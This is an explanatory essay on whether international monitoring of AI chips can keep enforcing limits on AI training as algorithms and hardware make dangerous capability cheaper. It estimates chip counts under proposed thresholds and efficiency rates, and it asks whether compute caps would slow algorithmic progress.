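# Whether monitoring of AI hardware can last as dangerous capability becomes cheaper

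## How monitoring of AI hardware works, and why it may stop working

Monitoring of AI hardware is a proposed way to enforce limits on AI development. Governments would agree to ban the training of AI systems above a certain size, or to require permission for it, and inspectors would check compliance by watching the specialised chips that training requires. Most detailed plans for an international agreement on AI depend on this. They make sense because the most capable systems need thousands of chips, which fill large buildings and draw as much electricity as a town. That may change, because researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing, and manufacturers keep selling faster chips. Both reduce the amount of hardware that inspectors would have to find.

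### Compute and how to count it

Compute, short for computing power, can mean either the total amount of calculation a job takes or the stock of machines available to do it. The unit for the total is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. AI developers use so many FLOPs that engineers write the totals as powers of ten, such as 10²⁴, which is a one followed by 24 zeros.

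The machines are AI chips, processors that do many of these operations at once. The usual standard for comparison is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, which has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second. If everyone on Earth did one multiplication a second, they would need about a day and a half to match one second of its work. Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total computing speed.

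Developers use compute in two stages. In training, they feed a program enormous amounts of text or other data and adjust a large set of numbers, the model, until it performs well. They then run the model to answer users' questions. Anyone who has the numbers can copy the trained model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Training takes far more. The paper cites an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. At 30 per cent of peak speed, the paper's assumption for real use, a single H100 would need about 2,100 years to do that much arithmetic, and ten thousand H100s would need eleven weeks.

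An agreement can therefore set its compute threshold, the amount above which it bans, licenses or monitors the work, in total FLOP, number of chips, or both. Among the proposals that name a figure, the limit that no training run may exceed ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

### Why inspectors would watch chips

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI, wrote what has become the founding statement of this approach. An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once it is published. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects, and while one owner is using a chip, nobody else can.

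The case for monitoring compute rests on four properties. Developers need large amounts of it, so their work is hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, for example, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Whoever holds the chips can deny others access, if necessary by shutting off the power. Chips have measurable specifications, so officials can count them and add up their computing power. Finally, the chips come from very few suppliers. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can build.

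Monitoring AI hardware matters because compute has a lot to do with what a model can do. Performance on the task a model trains for rises predictably as developers use more FLOP, which is why the compute in notable training runs doubled about every six months from 2010 to the early 2020s. A very large training run is therefore a rough warning that a very capable model is coming, but some very capable models need far less compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any earlier method, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-4.

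Governments regulate most industries' products rather than their inputs, and could try the same with AI. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on use to play a part but doubt they would be enough for the worst risks. A finished model runs on so few chips that officials could not find every copy, and thieves or foreign governments that stole a model would ignore the rules. Training a model takes enough chips that officials can detect it. AI chips for data centres also made up less than one per cent of advanced chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so inspectors could ignore phones and laptops.

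### What a monitoring regime has to do

A monitoring regime is the set of rules, inspections and records that parties to an agreement use to check that nobody is using compute for forbidden AI work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals and sorts the more than thirty kinds of measure in them by purpose. A regime has to keep monitored chips to permitted uses, bring new chips under monitoring, and find undeclared facilities, meaning unreported sites with enough chips to break the agreement.

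There are more ideas for keeping monitored chips to permitted uses than for any other part of monitoring. Inspectors could live on site, install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a process in which the operator logs what the chips have done, outsiders check the log, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip hours are too few for a forbidden training run. They estimate that most of the technical tools need years of research first, though they think physical access to the buildings can often substitute for them. Experts disagree more about safeguards inside the chips. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief, expert estimates for these ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars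 to impossible. As a last resort, inspectors can cut the power to the building, which works with today's technology.

To bring new chips under monitoring, officials would follow each one from the factory through packaging and testing to a declared data centre. The small number of suppliers makes this look feasible, but recent experience with export controls is less encouraging. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 in breach of American rules. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. American officials were not following individual chips from the factory, as a treaty regime would, and they had no help from Beijing. Still, the scale of the smuggling shows why tracking chips needs a dedicated system.

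Analysts can look for undeclared facilities using satellite images, electricity use, sales records and informants. All of these sources provide less evidence as the site gets smaller, and detection by satellite starts to get difficult at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The detection floor is the size of the smallest undeclared facility that monitors can reliably find. Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites.

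The three jobs depend on each other. If no new chip escapes tracking, the search for hidden sites only has to account for chips that existed before the agreement. If the search fails, inspectors see only the compute that owners choose to show them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a falling threshold to make tracking and supervising known chips more expensive but still workable, since inspectors deal with each chip individually. They expect the search for hidden sites to become intractable. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility and only specialised AI chips, not gaming hardware or ordinary processors.

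### The erosion argument

Long before anyone had drafted a treaty, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, had set out why restraint might not last. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, listed reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would kill everyone. His fourth point answers people who suggest that we could simply decide not to build it. It is very compressed, and it helps to spell out the steps:

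1. Chips are already all over the world, and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing the improvements.
2. So a dangerous system takes less and less compute to build, while a given budget buys more and more of it.
3. So weaker and weaker actors, with smaller shares of the world's computing power, become able to build one. Yudkowsky puts it at five more actors within two years of the leader.
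4. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they take themselves off the list of possible builders, but the list goes on growing.
5. Joint restraint therefore delays the deadline for learning to make such systems safe. It does not remove the deadline, unless progress in hardware and in software stops completely, everywhere.

Yudkowsky gives no derivation for the two years and the five actors, but his argument doesn't depend on them. It does depend on the trend continuing while the powerful hold back, which is open to doubt because the large companies that would be restrained produce many of the improvements. The argument also doesn't establish whether the delay would last three years or fifty. The claim that chips are everywhere describes a world without monitoring, which a treaty would aim to change. Tracking could change this for new AI chips but could do little about published algorithms.

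The MIRI agreement, a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and put any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring. Sixteen H100s at 30 per cent of peak speed would take between six and seven years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a group small enough to escape monitoring is no great worry today. But if algorithmic efficiency improved a hundredfold, the same capability would take only 10²² FLOP, and the same 16 chips would finish the run in 24 days. The time this improvement would take depends on the efficiency rate, g, which is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. To illustrate, it would take a little over four years with a g of 3 and two years with a g of 10. Faster chips would add to the problem, because a run of the same number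 of FLOP would need fewer chips and a smaller building.

People who favour governing AI through compute anticipated this problem. Sastry and colleagues listed algorithmic and hardware progress first among the reasons the approach might fail. They wrote that it works best when a given capability takes a lot of compute, compute is expensive, and using a lot of it requires a large data centre, and that long-run trends are slowly weakening all three conditions. Scher and Thiergart likewise count algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification.

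*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, gives the plainest version of the advocates' partial reply. As long as bigger training runs keep producing better models, the best models will come from the few actors with the most compute, and governments can regulate those actors. This is a good answer to worries about who is ahead, but a poor one if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to design a new pathogen, because the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. A treaty that caps training makes this problem worse, because the leaders would stop pulling ahead and everyone else's cheaper systems would catch up with the best models the treaty allows.

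If monitoring only delays the danger, its value depends on what happens during the delay. An endpoint is a condition under which the agreement could end or change without the danger returning. An obvious candidate would be a dependable method for making very capable systems safe. AI might help reach an endpoint through bounded AI tasks, which have a defined result after which the system stops, such as proving a stated theorem. Yudkowsky was dismissive of relying on systems that are safe because they are weak. He wrote that a sponge is safe too, but building one does not stop a competitor from building something dangerous six months later.

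### Where things stand in December 2026

No country has yet signed a treaty that limits AI development and lets others verify the limits. Proposals include the MIRI agreement and Plan A, the US-China agreement that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommended in its July 2026 scenario "AI 2040". Some people in the industry now also call for restraint. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and urged coordination with China (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Two months later he outlined legislation with "speed limits" but called a full stop or pause infeasible and undesirable (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Governments have agreed only to much looser measures. At the end of September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls,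 audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The same month the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). At their next meeting, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Researchers are still studying how to verify limits on AI. In late November a group of Chinese and Western experts compared several ways for the two countries to check each other's claims, and concluded that finding arrangements both could accept will take more research, more testing and more contact with officials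 (Shih, Song and colleagues, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026).

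## Estimate how fast the required computing power falls

Whether the erosion argument describes an urgent problem or a distant one depends on how much compute a dangerous system takes today and on the efficiency rate, g, at which that amount falls. Nobody knows either number precisely, but the evidence is good enough to convert each proposed threshold into a number of chips and estimate how quickly that number shrinks.

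### The thresholds on offer

The MIRI agreement has the lowest limits of any proposal that names a figure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require approval and monitoring for training runs starting at 10²² FLOP and ban them at 10²⁴. They chose low limits because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and they think a threshold that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. They also expect training methods to improve before any agreement takes effect, so that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will by then produce a better model, perhaps a much better one, than it did in 2025. Some models that anyone can already download took more computing power to train than the ban would allow, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and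 OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴.

Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would allow larger training runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues set their threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and require a licence from 10²⁵, and Aguirre proposes the same two figures.

Under existing laws, a developer that crosses a threshold has to report, test and document its model, but may go on training. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025) expected between 103 and 306 models to have passed that mark by the end of 2028. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶, according to the Chinese technology news site 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). California is still working out how to implement its law a year after passing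 it (Ziosi, *Trust but Verify*, 2026).

The debate over a federal law has moved towards a lower threshold. Since June, Anthropic has called for one of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected on 30 November that this would burden small developers and help rich ones. The article puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

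Two thresholds with the same number can cover different work. Most estimates of training compute include only the last pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The EU Act also counts later fine-tuning and the compute used to make artificial training data, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains. This made little difference when officials were drafting the Act, because pre-training then took 90 to 99 per cent of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success, and into distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. A treaty that counted only pre-training would miss this growing part of the work.

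### From FLOP to chips

Inspectors look for hardware, so a threshold in FLOP has to become a number of chips:

chips needed = compute ÷ (speed × utilisation × time)

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. At 50 per cent utilisation, meaning it averages half its peak speed, one chip does about 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). Dividing each threshold by that figure gives the number of chips needed to reach it in one 90-day run.

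| Total FLOP | Where it is the threshold | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI agreement (approval and monitoring) | 3 |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI agreement (ban) | 257 |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues; Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre (licence); EU AI Act (extra duties) | 2,570 |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (safety duties) | 25,700 |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre (ban) | 257,000 |

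These figures depend on the assumed utilisation and length of the run. At 30 per cent utilisation, which Sastry and colleagues assume, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 43,000 chips to finish in 90 days. A developer training for a year at 50 per cent utilisation would need only about 6,300. Training for longer is the easiest way to make up for a shortage of chips, so a regime that assumes 90-day runs will underestimate what a small site can do.

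### What a leading model takes today

Until December 2026 outsiders had to guess how much compute the best models used. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining loss over time and suggested that companies use it to set common limits on their progress. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) mainly discusses whether loss is a good basis for limits, but its remark about compute matters most for a monitoring regime.

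Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and in "many cases they used considerably less", according to an article quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said the same on social media and included models that had pushed the frontier of capabilities. According to backslashN, McCandlish's posts also made clear that the total includes reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. The total is therefore low even though it counts more than most published estimates do.

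According to 机器之心's summary, Kaplan argues that algorithms have improved so fast that they now account for most of the growth in ability, and that total training compute has become a much worse guide to a model's strength than its loss. Kaplan predicts that, as research becomes more productive, a developer that did not limit its own pace might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. Kaplan adds, however, that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning all use a great deal of it. This matters to treaty designers because a developer may need far more chips to discover a method than to apply it once.

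The statement covers most, but not all, of the year's models, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* also correctly reports. Anthropic has not named the exceptions. Vladimir_Nesov, replying to backslashN on the discussion site LessWrong, pointed out that the largest models, sold as Mythos and Fable, could have used more computing power, and that Opus 5.5 probably could have too. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would put Anthropic's biggest models above the thresholds in California and New York, and many of its other strong models below them.

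Nesov had earlier guessed that the first Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of work. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the number of chips to about 25,000. The FLOP estimate fell by more than half, partly because Nesov no longer assumed that Anthropic had used 8-bit numbers. An H100 does 8-bit operations about twice as fast as the more precise 16-bit kind, and on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the ratio is 4.4. If a treaty sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP without specifying the number format, the permitted number of chips is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or more.

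A starting point of 10²⁶ FLOP is reasonable for the projections below. Most of the strong Claude models of 2026 used no more than this, though the very strongest probably used more. The figure is not a direct estimate of the compute a dangerous model would take, which might be more than anyone has yet used or, for a narrow danger such as designing pathogens, considerably less.

### Measuring the efficiency rate

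Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from models that reach the same level of ability with different amounts of compute, because they can't observe it directly. In the simplest version, they pick a test and a score, find the models that reached the score, and look up when each came out and how much compute its training took. The smallest amount of compute used to reach the score falls from year to year, and g is the rate of that fall.

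Most later work starts from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. The tests measure how well a model predicts the next word in two standard collections of text, WikiText and the Penn Treebank. Ho and Besiroglu's team found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months. A halving time of m months corresponds to

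g = 2^(12/m)

so eight months gives a g of 2.8, which people usually round to 3. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from five to fourteen months, which means a g between 1.8 and 5.3. Over five years the slow end of that range cuts the compute requirement about 20-fold, and the fast end cuts it about 4,100-fold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research with a nine-month doubling, for image recognition as well as language models, and that works out at a g of 2.5.

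A weakness of the method is that a test can't distinguish a good model from a better one once both score near the maximum, and many tests reach that point within months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a statistical scale that joins many tests together to compare models that had never taken the same one. Their estimate of efficiency gains was higher than earlier estimates, though broadly consistent with them.

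The newest direct measurement is lower. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han trained their own models rather than collecting other people's results. They took one published model recipe and one public body of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data alone gave the same scores with 12 times less compute, and the newer recipes alone with 3.7 times less. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a reduction of about 44-fold over six years, or a g of about 1.9.

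### Why the estimates disagree

Patel and Han's experiments were tiny. One H100 at 50 per cent utilisation performs 10¹⁹ FLOP in under six hours, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is ten million times larger. The difference in scale matters because some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Experiments on small models would then miss most of the gain.

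There is evidence that much of the past gain in algorithmic efficiency depended on the size of the training run. At Ho and Besiroglu's rate, efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested the main innovations of those years on small models and could explain less than a 100-fold gain, even after adding gains that others had measured. Most of the rest came from one design change, whose advantage grew with the size of the run.

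Patel and Han's figure probably understates how fast the required computing power falls at the frontier. But the developer inspectors worry about has few chips, and some of the frontier's improvements would help less at that scale. Useful runs may also have a minimum size, although no one has measured it. Patel and Han warn that better data probably matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb a good deal of poor text. That would make their figure too high for large runs, so it isn't certain whether the figure is too high or too low overall.

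The choice of starting model can instead make g look too high. Some developers have made up for inefficient methods by using enormous amounts of compute, and many observers put Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 in this group. If an analyst starts the clock at such a model, the next model with the same ability looks far more efficient. The drop is real, but much of it comes from removing waste that a better developer would have avoided from the start. A measurement that follows only the most efficient models gives a lower g. Treaty designers need that lower figure for the long run, and the higher one as a reminder that an existing model's known compute may be far more than its ability requires.

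Most of the estimates also leave out gains made after pretraining. According to the figures that 机器之心 reproduces from Kaplan's article, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, yet they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability, which combines many tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a much lower score, 137 against 149. Reinforcement learning, which takes compute of its own, made the difference. A measure based only on text prediction would show no progress across the three Sonnet models.

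Progress may also have sped up since the older studies ended. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted one straight line to OpenAI's loss figures before February 2026 and another to those after. Loss fell about seven times faster after the break. This isn't a sevenfold increase in g, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute. The analysis also has only a few months of data after the break, and 机器之心 reports from it that general test scores did not speed up nearly as much. Still, OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves both bend downwards in 2026, and Kaplan attributes Anthropic's progress mainly to algorithms.

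A g of 3 remains the most sensible central value. The longest record supports it, and the later work with the joined-up tests suggests a slightly higher value. A g of 1.9 is a fair slow case, since Patel and Han measured it carefully but at a scale where some improvements barely show up. I'm wary of any exact figure for a fast case, but 10 is convenient because two years of progress at the historical rate in a single year would give 9. Nobody has shown that such a rate could last. All three cases treat g as constant, though limits on compute might lower it.

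### Sudden jumps

Progress is uneven, with occasional large jumps that an average rate doesn't show. Most of the gain that Gundlach and Fogelson's team traced came from the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly every large language model now uses. Ho and Besiroglu's team credited it with a 7.2-fold gain in efficiency, equal to about 22 months of ordinary progress at a g of 3. Gundlach and Fogelson's results suggest that the jump was even larger for big training runs, because the transformer's lead over the older design widens as training grows.

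A jump of size J divides the requirement by J on top of the yearly decline, so the compute needed after t years is the initial compute ÷ (J × gᵗ). Another 7.2-fold jump from today's 10²⁶ FLOP would cut the number of H100s needed for a 90-day run from 25,700 to about 3,600. Inspectors might learn of the jump only afterwards, since a company has no reason to announce a secret advantage. Smaller jumps seem to be common. Nesov guesses that the new methods of 2026 have tripled the effective compute of a given run, so that a model at Fable 5's level would now take 10²⁶ FLOP rather than 3 × 10²⁶.

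The historical average already includes these jumps, so adding one to the forecast for every year would count them twice. A designer should use the average to estimate how long a threshold will last, then check whether the monitoring regime would survive a sevenfold drop in required computing power in the first year.

### Faster and cheaper chips

The price of computing power also falls. Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos found in *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (2023) that the computing speed a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years for machine learning chips, or grows about 1.4-fold a year. Combined with a g of 3, this means the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls about 4.2-fold a year.

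Suppose an H100 rents for two dollars an hour. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours and costs $111 million, which only large companies and governments can raise. After five years of algorithmic progress at a g of 3, the same capability costs about $460,000. Cheaper chips lower that to about $88,000, which a small firm could borrow.

Faster chips don't change the figures in the next table, because H100-equivalents already account for chip speed. But they do let the same computing power fit in a smaller building. If a future chip is four times as fast as an H100, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only 250 of those chips.

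### Chips needed, year by year

The full calculation combines the two formulas:

compute needed after t years = initial compute ÷ gᵗ

chips needed = compute ÷ (speed × utilisation × time)

The table starts from 10²⁶ FLOP and assumes the same 90-day run and 50 per cent utilisation. For example, if g is 3, the requirement after three years is 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing that by 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP per chip gives about 950 chips.

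| Years from now | g = 1.9 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25,700 | 25,700 | 25,700 |
| 1 | 13,500 | 8,600 | 2,570 |
| 2 | 7,100 | 2,860 | 257 |
| 3 | 3,750 | 950 | 26 |
| 4 | 1,970 | 320 | 3 |
| 5 | 1,040 | 106 | 1 |

At the historical rate, a run that now fills a large data centre would in five years need about as many chips as a university department might own. At Patel and Han's slower rate, it would still need more than a thousand. By the figure at the bottom of the last column, a single H100 would finish the run in 23 days, but an H100 has too little memory to hold a large model during training.

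The same formula shows how the low thresholds become outdated. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At a g of 3, an equally capable model would take about 5 × 10²³ FLOP by December 2026, half of what the MIRI agreement would allow. At a g of 1.9 it would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴, which the agreement would still ban. So even the strictest proposal may already permit models as capable as ones that needed well over its limit when it was written. This was expected, so the agreement would let the parties lower the thresholds and would also restrict research into better algorithms.

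Uncertainty about g matters much more than uncertainty about the starting point. If the dangerous level of ability takes three times as much compute as the table assumes, every row moves back by one year at a g of 3 and by about 20 months at a g of 1.9. By comparison, the requirement falls to 1,000 chips in 17 months at a g of 10, just under three years at a g of 3, and a little over five years at a g of 1.9. A better estimate of g would therefore be more useful to a treaty designer than a better estimate of the compute used to train Anthropic's largest model. Most of the data needed to estimate g is held by the companies, which know the compute and test scores of every model they have trained.

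## Judge whether limits on computing power slow efficiency gains

The chip counts above are based on g staying the same after an agreement takes effect. But the historical g of about 3 comes from years in which AI developers had far more computing power every year. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If researchers need a growing supply of chips to find better methods, an agreement that freezes the supply will also lower g, and its thresholds will stay effective for longer. If they need only a few chips, the thresholds will become ineffective as quickly as the chip counts above imply.

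### What past discoveries cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first direct attempt to find out. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models, which anyone could download and whose developers had described the training in detail. For each improvement, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to add up the FLOP of all its experiments and work out how fast the hardware was.

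Some of the improvements took very little computation to develop. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all its models, on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 at 50 per cent utilisation would do that much arithmetic in 22 hours. Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no FLOP because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so they could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware at once. For example, the experiments for ZeRO, a way of spreading a model over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

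Barnett then asked how many of the improvements researchers could still have made under a cap. Limiting each project to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, would have ruled out about half of them. So would limiting each project to eight H100s, half the number the MIRI agreement would leave unmonitored. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would probably have to combine them with legal limits on research.

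If every improvement had mattered equally, losing the blocked half would have made efficiency grow half as fast, cutting g from 3 to 1.7. The requirement would then have taken almost six years to fall from 25,700 chips to 1,000, rather than three. That would be a big gain for a treaty, but in fact a few improvements produced most of the progress.

The count is also uncertain in both directions. Barnett could include only published experiments, so the count leaves out failures, much of the later work to check that a method still helps in a large model, and the innovations that companies keep secret. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments, stop the bad ones sooner and run their hardware for longer.

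The compute that researchers use for a new method has also been growing, by about 2.5-fold a year in total FLOP. If that continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress. However, researchers with bigger machines tend to run bigger experiments even when they don't have to, so the compute they need may be growing more slowly than the compute they use.

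### Methods that work better in larger training runs

Limits on computing power can still matter after a method is found, because some methods do little for a developer with few chips. Researchers compare two methods by their compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs ten times as many FLOP to produce an equally good model, the gain is tenfold. Some improvements give about the same gain in training runs of any size, while the gain from a scale-dependent algorithm grows with the size of the run.

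In Davidson's invented example, mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text, barely helps a small run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. If developers discovered it while their runs were still fairly small and then made the runs a thousand times bigger, an analyst looking back would credit algorithms with a fourfold gain. But most of that gain would have depended on the additional chips, and without them it would have stayed small.

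Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, in a range of small sizes to measure how quickly the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend gives a gap of 77-fold at the training budgets of 2017 and about 350-fold at those of 2023. A better rule for dividing additional compute between a bigger model and more text gave another 3.7-fold gain, which also depended on scale. The other changes they tested, such as new ways of recording word order, together gave less than a tenfold gain, which was about the same at every size.

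Together, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the doublings in efficiency that the team could reconstruct. The team estimates that in very small runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have raised efficiency only 20-fold, a g of about 1.35. Faster hardware brought a larger gain over the same period.

These figures depend on a long extrapolation, from runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP to the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP that the team takes as typical of 2023. The team also did no experiments on training data, and their study stops before reinforcement learning became important. The lack of data experiments matters most, since newer text produced most of the gain in Patel and Han's small runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. A developer with few chips can use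 better data, so Patel and Han's g of 1.9 seems a safer guess for small runs than 1.35.

A separate set of experiments gives weaker support. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorted seven well-known advances into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones, and tested five of them on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Three compute-independent advances together cut the compute needed 3.5-fold in the smaller model. The two compute-dependent advances made the smaller model less efficient and left the larger model's efficiency roughly unchanged.

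That fits the theory, but the larger model was only about twice the size of the smaller one, and the compute-dependent methods never helped. The gain from the three compute-independent advances also fell to 1.8-fold in the larger model, so they were not really independent of size. The firmer result is that some improvements need little computing power. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware might slow progress but would not stop it. They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose developers worked under American export controls and used 2.8 million chip-hours, against 31 million for Meta's comparable Llama 3.1-405B. Meta's model was wasteful, which makes the contrast look larger than it should.

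Davidson's arithmetic for whether AI could improve itself explosively without more chips can also be used to estimate how far a treaty freezing computing power would lower g. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model. The efficiency gain appears to be 3.3-fold, but some of that may depend on the larger run. To remove that effect, the company could use its 2026 methods in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the gain without additional compute is 2.5-fold.

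The numbers are invented, but Davidson guesses that the actual correction is small, because companies measure their progress every few months and their runs don't grow much in that time. If so, freezing training runs at their present size would reduce g only modestly. An agreement that cut runs from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁴ would have a bigger effect, since developers would lose some of the gains they have already made.

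### A small developer outside the agreement

Scale-dependence gives a treaty only limited protection against small violators. Even if the best methods work only in huge runs, a group with a few hundred hidden chips could benefit from them, because a "huge" run in these studies is small by today's standards. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that the MIRI agreement would not cover, could do 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 19 days. By the extrapolation above, the transformer has its 350-fold advantage in a run of that size. Even a very small violator would therefore get most of the benefit of the past decade's discoveries.

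Scale-dependence would matter more for methods that nobody has found yet, because some of them may help only in runs larger than a hidden site could manage. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute would also make such methods harder to discover, since a very good idea can look mediocre in a small test.

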